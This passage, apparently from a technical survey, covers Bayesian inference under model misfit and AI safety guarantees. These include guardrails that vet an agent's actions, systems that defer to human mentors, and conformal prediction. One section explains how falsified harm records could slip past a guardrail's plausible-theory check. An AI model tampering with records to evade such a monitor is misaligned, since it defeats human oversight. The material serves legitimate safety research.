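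$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + n/\alpha}$$

The effective sample size λn then grows with n at first but never exceeds α. The user chooses α based on how much corruption to tolerate. For a coin, tolerating a shift of about 0.02 in the share of heads gives α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250.

Their example compares the hypothesis that a coin is fair with the hypothesis that it has some other, unknown bias. Suppose corruption makes a fair coin appear to land heads 51 percent of the time. After 51,000 heads in 100,000 tosses, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair is less than one in a million, while the coarsened posterior probability is about 96 percent. With 56,000 heads, well beyond the tolerance, the coarsened posterior probability falls below half a percent.

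With the two wrong coins, the outcome depends heavily on α. With α = 1,250, 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses give odds of about 90 to 1 for 0.6 instead of 400 quadrillion to 1, and the odds drift back toward even as tosses accumulate. But a learner that stops at 99 percent certainty will almost always have stopped long before then. Lowering α to 50 reduces the chance that it ever stops to about 1 percent. However, if the coin's bias really is 0.6, the posterior now levels off at 98.3 percent, just below the threshold, so the learner does not answer reliably even when its model is correct.

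Miller and Dunson say the main disadvantage of their method is that the posterior can be less certain than it should be when the misfit is smaller than expected. Choosing α takes judgement. *The evolution of genetic drift over 50,000 generations*, which applies the method to microbial lineages, set α to 500 because simulations suggested that this was the largest value that still had a modest effect.

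### Matching the spread of the estimate

The sandwich correction replaces the posterior's width with one that does not rely on the model's assumptions about noise. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, proposes an artificial normal posterior, centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with variance

$$\frac{S}{nV^2}$$

This is the formula given earlier for the estimate's actual variance, with V and S estimated from data. In the normal example, V is 1 and S is the sample variance, so the correction accounts for the variance of 9 that the model ignored. Müller shows that, in large samples, decisions based on this posterior generally have lower risk than decisions based on the original one. With several parameters, the correction can also adjust each width separately, whereas a single λ scales them all by the same factor.

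With this correction, the learner gives up the posterior's original shape and relies on a large-sample approximation. The interval also describes the parameter of the closest model, which may not be what the user wants to know. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2024) quotes Müller's own warning about this. For the drug that helps 90 percent of younger patients and 30 percent of older ones, a corrected interval around 84 percent can estimate the average very well and still mislead a doctor about every older patient.

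Bagging reaches a similar width by brute force. Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, draw B new datasets from the original one with replacement, compute an ordinary posterior from each, and average them:

$$P^*(h \mid e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} P(h \mid e_b)$$

The average reflects both the width of each posterior and how much the posteriors vary between resamples. In the normal example, its variance is (1 + 9)/n, or 10/n, slightly above the correct 9/n, so coverage is 96 percent. In simulated regressions with 50 observations, the bagged posterior did at least as well as the ordinary one in almost every setting. Bagging requires computing 50 to 100 posteriors instead of one. If the model is correct, bagging also doubles the variance, so an abstaining learner needs twice as many labels. A different resample size can remove the excess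 variance, but choosing that size requires estimating the real variance first.

In the two-coin example, bagging limits overconfidence more than a constant λ does. With 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, heads leads by 100, and resampling typically changes that lead by about 100 in either direction. About 84 percent of resamples favour 0.6 and the rest favour 0.4, so the bagged posterior for 0.6 is about 84 percent. Across large datasets of a fixed size, the bagged posterior for one coin or the other exceeds 99 percent only about 2 percent of the time, whereas the ordinary posterior does so in nearly every dataset. A learner that checks the bagged posterior after every toss will still see it pass 99 percent eventually.

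### Scoring a blend of hypotheses

All these posteriors except the coarsened one still narrow onto the closest hypothesis as data accumulate, at least when λ is constant. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, argue that this is the wrong goal when no single hypothesis can explain the data. For a set of weights Q on the hypotheses, write P_Q for the blended prediction. With the logarithmic score, the predictively oriented (PrO) posterior is the Q that minimises

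$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_Q(y_i) \;+\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \text{prior})}{n}$$

Ordinary Bayes minimises the same expression, except that the first term averages the hypotheses' individual log scores, so it puts nearly all the weight on whichever hypothesis scores best alone. The PrO posterior can spread the weight across several hypotheses if they predict better together. It explicitly optimises the blended score that made Bayes go wrong in the regression example, whereas SafeBayes avoids that score.

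Equal weights on the two coins predict heads with probability 0.5, which is correct. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, the PrO posterior for 0.6 is about 52.5 percent. A learner that requires 99 percent certainty in one hypothesis would abstain, while one that outputs the blended prediction would predict heads with probability 0.505, which is off by only 0.005.

In the normal example, the best blend gives the possible averages a variance of 8, which adds to the assumed noise variance of 1 to match the real variance of 9. The learner then predicts the distribution of the next measurement correctly, but its posterior for the average never narrows. The table compares the methods on this example for a learner that answers once its 95 percent interval extends no more than 0.1 on either side.

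| Posterior | Variance | Coverage of the average | Measurements before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/n | 49% | 385 |
| Tempered, λ = 1/9 | 9/n | 95% | 3,458 |
| Sandwich | about 9/n | 95% | about 3,458 |
| Bagged | about 10/n | 96% | about 3,842 |
| Predictively oriented | about 8 | nearly 100% | never answers |

McLatchie and colleagues tested the method on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, predicting each one's redshift from its colours and brightness. At nominal levels above 90 percent, the ordinary posterior's prediction intervals contained the true redshift less often than they should have, because the real distribution has a longer tail than the model allows. The PrO posterior's intervals had much better coverage.

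They prove that coverage becomes correct if some blend of the hypotheses matches the truth, which is a weaker form of realizability. This condition can still fail. In the example of the drug that helps only at doses 4 to 7, no blend matches the truth, because every threshold rule, and so every blend of them, makes a positive label at least as likely at dose 9 as at dose 5.

Predictively oriented posteriors are also hard to compute. They have no simple rule for adding one observation, which is awkward for an online learner. The original algorithm simulates many interacting particles and is impractical for high-dimensional problems. In *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) derive an approximation whose density is easy to evaluate at any point, which makes Monte Carlo sampling possible.

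### Testing whether any hypothesis fits

An empty version space is the simplest sign of misfit. A Bayesian learner can instead run a posterior predictive check. The learner draws a hypothesis from the posterior, simulates a dataset the same size as the real one, and computes a summary of it, such as the number of heads. After many repetitions, it checks whether the real data's summary falls within the simulated range.

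After 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, the ordinary posterior puts nearly all its probability on 0.6. That hypothesis predicts 6,000 heads, with a standard deviation of 49, so the real count is more than 19 standard deviations too low. Checking the prediction against the data reveals this poor fit, which the posterior doesn't show because it only compares 0.6 with 0.4.

Bagging also provides a test of fit. Huggins and Miller define a mismatch index that, for large samples, is 1 − 2v/v\*, where v is the variance of the ordinary posterior and v\* is the variance of the bagged posterior. The index is near zero when the model's noise assumptions hold and positive when the posterior is overconfident. In the normal example it is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A PrO posterior that stays wide or splits in two as data accumulate can also be a sign of misfit. On 5,988 putts by professional golfers, the PrO posterior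 for the effect of distance had two peaks, which McLatchie and colleagues suggest may reflect two groups of players.

A check can find only the kind of misfit that its summary statistic measures. In the normal example, checking the sample mean never reveals the misfit, because the posterior is centred on it. Checking the sample variance does. With 100 measurements, the sample variance under the model would be about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.14, but in the data it is about 9.

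The choice of summary matters as much for the drug. When all doses are equally common, the posterior settles on the rule t = 4 and its true error rate, so the total number of errors matches the model's prediction. A count for each dose would show that dose 9 never helps, although the model predicts that it helps 70 percent of the time. Counting this way is easy with ten doses, but with photographs or hospital records someone has to guess which groups of inputs to compare.

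A failed check shows that the model is wrong somewhere but not which answers are wrong, so it doesn't settle what to do next either. With enough data, even a harmless misfit fails. If 51,000 of 100,000 tosses are heads, the count is more than six standard deviations from what a fair-coin model predicts, yet 0.5 may be accurate enough for the user. A learner that abstained on everything after any failed check would therefore end up doing so even when its model was accurate enough to use.

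### Misfit that leaves no trace

These checks all use labels that the learner already has. If it has labels only for doses 1 to 7, the data would be identical whether doses 8 to 10 were helpful or toxic, so no calculation on that data can distinguish the two cases.

This problem is worse for a KWIK learner, because it never sees labels where it answers. The two-coin learner, for example, can stop collecting labels after 144 tosses, with heads leading by 12 and 78 heads in total. The hypothesis 0.6 predicts about 86 heads, with a standard deviation of 6, so a check at that point would find nothing unusual. The misfit would be obvious by 10,000 tosses, but the learner collects no labels after the 144th.

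### The cost of random audits

The obvious fix is to obtain labels for a random sample of the answers as well. Suppose a reviewer checks each answer with probability 2 percent, independently of everything else. Each wrong answer then has a 2 percent chance of detection, so the number of errors up to and including the first one caught averages

$$\frac{1}{0.02} = 50$$

In half of runs, the reviewer catches one of the first 35 errors, but in about one in twenty, more than 148 errors occur before the first catch.

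The average number of errors up to and including the first one caught does not depend on how rare errors are, though the waiting time does. If the three toxic doses make up half a percent of cases and the learner recommends them every time, the first catch comes after about 10,000 patients and 200 audits on average. Auditing 10 percent of answers would reduce the average from 50 errors to 10, and auditing half would reduce it to two. Only auditing every answer is certain to catch the first error. Even then, the audit prevents harm only if the result arrives before anyone acts on the answer.

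A clean record is also weak evidence when errors must be very rare. If 1,000 random audits find no error, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate on inputs like those is below about 0.3 percent. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million clean audits, which still would not limit the error rate on new kinds of inputs.

Under KWIK's rules, an audit counts as an abstention, because the learner sees a label only after ⊥. Auditing a fixed share of answers forever would therefore exceed any finite limit on abstentions. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* drops that limit and does not assume realizability. It compares the learner with the classifier in a given class that abstains least often while making no mistakes. Over T rounds, for any μ in (0, 1], the learner can keep its mistakes to about T^μ while abstaining roughly T^(1−μ) more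 times than that classifier, and this dependence on T is the best possible.

Random audits explain why the trade-off takes this form. Auditing one answer in T^μ uses about T^(1−μ) labels over the run, and a faulty rule makes about T^μ mistakes before an audit catches it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, limiting mistakes to about 1,000 over a million rounds requires about 1,000 extra abstentions, and limiting them to about 100 requires about 10,000.

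## Guarantees for AI systems that ask before acting

An AI system can apply the rule of agreement to its own actions by acting when its plausible hypotheses agree that an action is safe and asking a human when they don't. Taylor and colleagues wanted such a system to make no significant mistakes after a certain period, but a system whose posterior has become certain of a wrong model stops asking. Every guarantee of this kind therefore needs an assumption about the truth. Some authors make this assumption about the whole world, and others only about the human who answers the questions.

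### A grain of truth

In the 2016 talk that MIRI published, Taylor proposed an assumption that allows the prior to be wrong. The system has a prior Q over functions f, each of which gives a label to every input. The world draws its function from a different distribution P, which the system doesn't know. The grain-of-truth condition requires a constant c such that

$$Q(f) \;\ge\; \frac{P(f)}{c} \quad \text{for every } f$$

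The prior Q must give each function at least a fixed fraction 1/c of its true probability. If only one function h\* is possible, this means Q(h\*) ≥ 1/c, which is realizability with a minimum prior probability on the true function.

Two limits follow. Take any event E, such as a fatal error, and add up the condition over all the functions under which E happens:

$$P(E) = \sum_{f \in E} P(f) \;\le\; c \sum_{f \in E} Q(f) = c\,Q(E)$$

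An event with probability p under the system's prior therefore has a true probability of at most cp. The same inequality limits how much worse the system predicts than a predictor that uses the true distribution P. On the observed labels e, the difference in their total logarithmic loss is ln(P(e)/Q(e)), which is at most ln c.

With c = 1,000, the total excess loss is at most 6.9, however many labels the system predicts. The limit on risk is much stricter. To guarantee a real risk of at most one in a thousand, the system must keep its computed risk to at most one in a million. If it spreads that risk over 1,000 actions, each action can have a computed risk of only about one in a billion.

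These limits apply to probabilities that the system computes before it sees any data. Afterwards, Bayes' law gives

$$P(E \mid e) \;\le\; c\;\frac{Q(e)}{P(e)}\;Q(E \mid e)$$

For data drawn from P, the ratio Q(e)/P(e) is at most 1 on average, so it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. A system that recalculates its risk as it learns must therefore allow for a factor of c/δ. With c = 1,000 and δ = 1 percent, the factor is 100,000. To keep the real risk to at most one in a thousand, the computed risk must then be at most one in 100 million.

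Taylor reported early results suggesting that, at least in some settings, a system can do fairly well under this condition while avoiding catastrophes, but described the work as unfinished. The condition also doesn't specify how to obtain c, which the system can't calculate without knowing P.

### Imitating a demonstrator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a system that imitates a human demonstrator and can hand any decision back to the demonstrator. Earlier theorists of imitation assumed that the environment restarts, which undoes the damage from any mistake. The paper drops that assumption.

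The system has a list of demonstrator models, each of which gives the probability of every action after any history. It ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that model and all those ranked above it. For example, if the system imitates a pharmacist who approves or refuses requests, and α = 0.05, it keeps each model of the pharmacist whose posterior is at least 5% of that combined posterior.

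| Model | Posterior | Chance of approving | Chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| C | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 1% | 0% | 100% |

The system drops model D because 1 percent is less than 0.05 times the total. For each action, it then takes the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns, which is 50 percent for approving and 10 percent for refusing. It acts with those probabilities and asks the pharmacist the remaining 40 percent of the time. With α = 0.005, model D would stay, so the system would never approve a request unaided and would ask 90 percent of the time.

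If the true model has prior w, the chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w. While it remains, the lowest probability can't exceed the demonstrator's own, so the system never takes an action unaided that the demonstrator would never take. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the system asks less and less often. With |A| possible actions, the cubes of its query probabilities add up, on average, to at most

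$$\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

The guarantee is far weaker for bad outcomes that the demonstrator has some small chance of causing. With two actions, two equally likely models, α = 0.05 and 100 steps, the theorem limits the system's chance of causing such an outcome to less than 100 percent only if the demonstrator's chance is below about 10⁻⁹²³.

In a simulated test, the system took over from a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It had 531,441 models, including the correct one, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs it asked about 487 times on average, or for about 4 percent of recommendations, and no client quit. The formula above gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ questions for this case, so the theorem alone would have allowed the system to ask every time.

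The proofs assume that the true demonstrator is one of the models. If the pharmacist approves only doses 4 to 7 but every model is a threshold rule, the system can approve dose 9 without asking, as the enumeration learner did. Cohen and colleagues concede that a computer model will never match a real demonstrator exactly. They think it plausible that a good approximation would be enough, but they do not prove it.

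### Bounding the risk of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of plausible set to build a guardrail, which checks actions that another AI system proposes. The hypotheses are theories that predict the data and give each action a probability of harm. The guardrail rejects an action if any plausible theory gives it a probability of harm above a threshold.

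Suppose the true theory has prior w. Under that theory, the inverse of its posterior never rises on average as data arrive, so the probability that the posterior ever falls below δw is at most δ. If α is less than δw, the true theory stays in the set throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest risk estimate in the set is then at least as high as the real risk. The argument holds even when observations depend on one another and on the system's earlier actions.

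With w = 1/1,000 and δ = 1 percent, α must be below 1/100,000. A theory with a posterior of 0.001 percent can then block an action, which may make the guardrail too cautious to be useful. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

One experiment tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which exploded if a payout was too high. The average payouts depended on ten hidden bits, so there were 1,024 theories, and the true one was always among them. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, but when α was close to 1 it rejected few and explosions were common. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when the threshold was 10 percent, because taking 25 actions with a 10 percent risk each gives a 93 percent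 chance of an explosion.

If the true theory has no prior weight, no value of α satisfies the condition. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent observations the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, but the guardrail then limits only the harm those theories predict. In the earlier example where toxic doses are rare, the closest theory gives dose 9 a 99.5 percent chance of helping, so a guardrail with a 1 percent threshold would allow it.

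The plausible set offers some protection against falsified records. Suppose one theory predicts harm and another predicts recorded harm. They fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate, so both are likely to stay in the set if α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. But if an attempt succeeds, the false record becomes evidence for the second theory.

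Bengio's nonprofit LawZero has since developed this approach under the name Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to increase a system's intelligence while limiting its means of acting and its pursuit of goals. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system may withhold what it knows but won't lie, so people can trust it when it is highly confident. But an honest system can still be wrong, like the learner that recommends dose 9 while reporting its posterior accurately.

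In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal safety case by a team under Bengio, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The safety case's theorems limit the probability that training produces a predictor whose deployment, even behind a guardrail, raises the odds of a harmful event by more than a set amount. Humans describe the harmful event in ordinary language, and the posterior covers several interpretations of that description. This helps with ambiguous instructions, as long as the posterior includes the intended interpretation. According to the paper, the threshold needs a separate analysis where abstaining is itself risky, as it is for a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

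### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use no prior over worlds. They object that Bayesian methods need a prior that contains the true world model, or an approximation to it, and a posterior that can be computed in practice. Their agent learns what a human mentor would do only by asking. Over T steps, the agent's total chance of catastrophe should exceed the mentor's by an amount that shrinks to zero as T grows, and the share of steps on which it asks should also shrink to zero.

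An assumption called local generalization replaces the prior. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance d from the present one, the chance of catastrophe on that step rises by at most Ld, for some constant L. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure the distance to the nearest relevant situation it has asked about.

This assumption isn't enough on its own. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1, and there are 10,000 equal sections, each with its own safe action. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps must guess in at least 9,000 sections. It is wrong on about 450,000 steps, each with an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about one in 77,000, compared with 100 percent for the mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks on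 a vanishing share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the run grows.

They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the inputs aren't too concentrated in a few places.

1. It keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class, and sometimes asks the mentor at random to update the weights.
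2. At each step it picks a policy according to the weights and considers that policy's action.
3. It finds the nearest earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor chose the same action.
4. If that situation is farther away than a distance ε, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

The proof separately bounds the number of wrong actions and the risk each one adds. Only the first bound requires the mentor's policy to be in the class. The second follows from local generalization, which limits the added risk to Lε per wrong action. If the class does not contain the mentor's policy, each error still adds at most Lε, but errors may continue for the whole run. With L = 1 and ε = 0.001, a single error adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk, but a million of them could make a catastrophe almost certain.

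The usefulness of the second limit also depends on the distance measure. In the drug example, dose 7 helps and dose 8 is toxic, so the risk can jump from 0 to 100 percent over a distance of 1. Local generalization then holds only if L is at least 1, and ε must be far smaller than one dose to make Lε small, so the agent would have to ask about every dose. As with the approximation error D, a user who doesn't know L can't tell how strong the guarantee is.

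Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect the situations they face later, sometimes irreversibly. They compare the agent's whole run with what the mentor's would have been, so if the agent makes an irreversible mistake early, all the losses that follow count against it. They prove that the average loss per step and the rate of asking for help both approach zero, again assuming that the mentor's policy is in the policy class.

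The number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for n = 1 and about 530,000 for n = 10. The authors say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It assumes a perfect measure of distance, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one.

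Plaut and Sarah Liaw studied an agent that has no mentor and can only follow an existing policy or do nothing. They assume that the policy works in the most familiar situation, and that its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to find out whether the policy works there, so no algorithm can guarantee that the agent's average loss approaches zero.

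### Can a broad enough prior include the truth?

Cohen and colleagues point out that the list of models can include every program that computes a policy, with each K-bit program given a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. One can list and weight theories of the world the same way. The prior then includes the true theory as long as some program can compute the world's probabilities, which is a much weaker assumption than linear costs or a threshold rule for a drug.

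The difficulty is the size of c. If the shortest correct program has K bits, c is about 2ᴷ.

| Length of the program | c | Excess log loss, at most | Computed risk needed for a real risk of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1,000 | 10 bits | 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 bits | about 10³⁰ | 100 bits | 10⁻³³ |
| 1,000 bits | about 10³⁰¹ | 1,000 bits | 10⁻³⁰⁴ |

A thousand bits is only about two lines of text, so a program that describes the world would be much longer. This hardly matters for prediction, which depends only on the logarithm of c, because an excess loss of 1,000 bits is negligible over a billion predictions. But a safety guarantee depends on c itself. A broader prior is more likely to include the truth, but it weakens the guarantee. The choice of programming language also affects c, which is about 10³⁰ times larger if one language needs 100 more bits than another to express the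 truth.

Under a broad prior, data can make up for the truth's small initial weight, but only if wrong models make their mistakes early. Cohen and colleagues suggest training the system on many demonstrations first and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half the weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, one observation nearly doubles the weight on the truth, so about 1,000 such observations would make up for 1,000 bits. But many programs may match the demonstrator on every request so far and differ only on a kind of request that hasn't come up. Ordinary data don't separate these programs from the truth, and the difference matters most in rare, dangerous situations.

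A more basic objection is Demski and Garrabrant's argument in *Embedded Agency* that a learner can't fully model a world that includes it. Extending the prior to all computable worlds doesn't answer this, because a learner that correctly weighs every computable world is not itself computable, so the prior leaves out any world that contains it. Limiting how long each hypothesis may run can make the learner computable. But running all the hypotheses takes longer than running any one of them, so a world that contains the learner is still excluded.

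One reply is that a system that imitates or consults a human needs a correct model only of that human's choices, and the human doesn't contain the system. This avoids the problem of self-reference, which is an advantage of Cohen's and Plaut's approaches. But it doesn't make the human easy to model, as Cohen and colleagues' concession shows.

Another reply is that a close approximation should be enough. For the grain-of-truth condition, however, small errors multiply over a run. For the fair coin with a prior split equally between 0.4 and 0.6, the smallest c that works is

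$$\left(\frac{0.25}{0.24}\right)^{n/2}$$

for an even number of tosses n. That is about 8 for 100 tosses and about 730 million for 1,000. Hypotheses of 0.49 and 0.51 are ten times closer to the truth, but they only make the problem take 100 times as long to appear. A system that runs indefinitely therefore has no fixed c unless its errors shrink fast enough over time.

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists both difficulties as open problems. The first is to find guarantees that still hold when the agent is part of its environment and the environment can modify it. The second is to find an algorithm whose average loss approaches zero even if some mistakes are irreversible and the true environment is outside the hypothesis class. The institute knows of no earlier work that solves either problem, and suggests password-guessing games as the standard test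 for the second.

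## Guarantees that need no fully correct hypothesis

Most of the guarantees in the previous section hold only if one of the system's models, either of the world or of the human it consults, is exactly right. Two approaches don't need a fully correct model. Conformal prediction assumes nothing about the hypotheses and relies instead on future examples resembling past ones. The other approach still assumes that some hypothesis is true, but allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

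### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around the output of any model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a simple version called the split procedure.

1. Fit a model to one part of the labelled data, by any method.
2. Take n other labelled examples, the calibration set, and give each a score for how badly the model fits it, such as the size of the prediction error.
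3. Choose a permitted error rate α. Sort the scores from smallest to largest, and let q be the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score would be at most q.

Suppose a model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. On nine calibration patients, its errors are 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 points. For 80 percent coverage, the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so q is the eighth smallest error, which is 8 points. If the model predicts a drop of 15 points for the next patient, the procedure outputs the interval from 7 to 23.

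The guarantee is

$$P\big(y_{n+1} \in C(x_{n+1})\big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

where C(x) is the set of labels that the procedure outputs for x. It requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the n + 1 examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool.

If the ten patients are exchangeable, the new patient's error is equally likely to hold any of the ten places in the ranking, so with probability 8/10 it is among the eight smallest and can't exceed q. This proof doesn't involve the true function, so the guarantee holds however wrong the model is. A bad model has large calibration errors, which make the intervals wide.

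The split procedure corrects the intervals that were too narrow because a learner assumed a variance of 1 instead of 9. With a large calibration set, the 95 percent interval for the next measurement would extend about 5.9 on either side instead of 1.96, even if nobody knew that the variance was wrong.

The 80 percent is an average over calibration sets as well as over patients. With independent data and no tied scores, intervals calibrated on nine patients have about a 7 percent chance of covering fewer than 60 percent of future patients. Larger sets are much more reliable. With 999 examples and a target of 95 percent, coverage is almost always between 93 and 97 percent.

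### Reading a set of labels as an abstention

With yes-or-no labels, the procedure outputs a set containing one label, both or neither. A set with both amounts to "I don't know". *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) extends this to any number of labels. The user chooses the largest set size that is still useful, and the system defers to someone else when the set is larger or empty.

For the drug that helps only at doses 4 to 7, the threshold rule t = 4 is wrong on doses 8, 9 and 10. Suppose the score is 0 if a label matches the rule and 1 if it doesn't, and α is 5 percent. If all doses are equally common, about 30 percent of the calibration scores are 1, so q is 1. Every set then contains both labels, and the learner always abstains. If the toxic doses, 8 to 10, make up only half a percent of cases, q is 0 and the learner never abstains. It recommends dose 9 whenever it comes up, and its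 guarantee still holds because 99.5 percent of its answers are right.

Coverage also counts every abstention as correct, since a set with both labels always contains the true one. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) works out what this means for the answers that a learner does give. Empty sets are always wrong, so if the overall error rate is exactly α,

$$\text{error rate of single-label answers} = \frac{\alpha - P(\text{empty set})}{P(\text{single label})}$$

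If α is 5 percent, no set is empty and the learner abstains on 80 percent of inputs, then a quarter of its answers are wrong. The user doesn't know how often sets are empty or contain a single label, and has to estimate both probabilities by counting such sets. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) adjusts the sets so that they contain a single label more often, with the same coverage. With two possible labels and no empty sets, this spreads the same number of errors over more answers.

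A learner can get a guarantee for the inputs it selects by calibrating on inputs selected in the same way. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider a company that screens drug candidates and follows up only those with a high predicted effect. The intervals for these candidates may contain the true effect much less than 95 percent of the time, because a high prediction is often an overestimate. If the company computes q only from calibration candidates that pass the same screen, coverage among the selected candidates is again at least 95 percent. The screen must treat all the data alike, regardless of order.

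An abstaining learner can use this result by first deciding whether to answer, and then which labels to output. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold for each decision, to keep the label sets as small as possible while meeting a minimum answer rate and a maximum risk on the accepted inputs.

### Why coverage at every input is impossible

A patient wants to know whether a prediction is reliable for someone like them, but an average guarantee covers only patients as a whole. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 percent of patients but always wrong for patients under 25. This doctor would still meet a 95 percent average guarantee.

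A stronger guarantee would require 95 percent coverage at each input separately, whatever the distribution of the data. When inputs never repeat, as with exact measurements, only useless methods can meet this guarantee. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version in which such a method must include each possible label with probability at least 95 percent at every input.

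Their proof adds a rare exception to the data, so that one case in a million has input x and label y, where x can be any input and y any label, however absurd. The guarantee applies to this distribution too, so the method must include y at x with probability at least 95 percent. But a sample of 1,000 examples has a 99.9 percent chance of containing no such case, and then it looks just like a sample from the original distribution. The method must therefore include y at x with probability at least 94.9 percent even when the exception doesn't exist. Making the exception rarer brings this figure as close to 95 percent as we like.

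As under l-bias, the data seen so far can't rule out an exception at the next input. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median label at each input.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement of 95 percent coverage within every group that makes up at least 10 percent of the population. A method with 99.5 percent coverage overall meets this requirement, because its errors affect at most 0.5 percent of the population, which is at most 5 percent of any such group. But the intervals become very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better.

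A learner can achieve coverage within groups if someone names a limited number of groups beforehand. It then computes a separate q for each group from that group's calibration examples. For the drug, each dose can be a group. Every calibration patient who took dose 8, 9 or 10 has a score of 1, so q is 1 for each of those doses and the learner abstains. At doses 1 to 7, the scores are all 0 and the learner gives the right answer. This holds however rare the toxic doses are, even though the learner still uses the same wrong rule.

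For 95 percent coverage, the learner needs at least 19 labeled calibration examples in each dose group. With fewer, the position in step 3 is higher than n and the procedure has to output every label. This requirement is manageable for ten doses. For more complex inputs, choosing the groups is as hard as it was for checks of fit, and coverage is again only an average within each group.

### Two objections from AI safety

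One of the two reasons Taylor and colleagues found conformal prediction insufficient is that it permits errors. Setting α to zero doesn't help, because the procedure then always outputs every label. Setting α to one in a million requires 999,999 calibration labels before the procedure can rule out any label, and a million answers would still contain up to one error on average.

They also object that exchangeability is only slightly weaker than assuming independent draws from one distribution. For example, photographs of tanks that the Soviets have disguised to fool the classifier are not exchangeable with the calibration set. KWIK allows inputs that depend on the system's own actions, and these are generally not exchangeable with the calibration set either.

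One advantage of exchangeability over realizability is that a learner can test it as data arrive. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a test that works like a running bet. The learner ranks each new score among the earlier ones, and its stake grows when new scores are unusually high. If the data are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1 percent. The score can depend on the input alone, so a KWIK learner could run this test even on inputs for which it receives no label. But the test would detect only changes that affect the chosen score, and the learner may make some errors before the test detects a change.

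### Coverage for arbitrary sequences

In 2021, Gibbs and Candès introduced a form of conformal prediction that doesn't need exchangeability. The version that Angelopoulos and colleagues present adjusts the threshold after every round:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha)$$

Here err is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. After a miss, the threshold rises and the next set is more inclusive. After a hit, it falls slightly. If all scores lie between 0 and B, the share of misses over T rounds differs from α by at most

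$$\frac{B+\eta}{\eta\,T}$$

This guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs and labels, even one that an adversary picks. With B = 1, η = 0.05 and α = 5 percent, the share of misses over 10,000 rounds is between 4.8 and 5.2 percent.

The proof relies on the threshold staying within a narrow range. Above B, every label qualifies, so the learner can't miss and the threshold falls. Below zero, no label qualifies, so the learner must miss and the threshold rises. Too many or too few misses would push the threshold out of this range.

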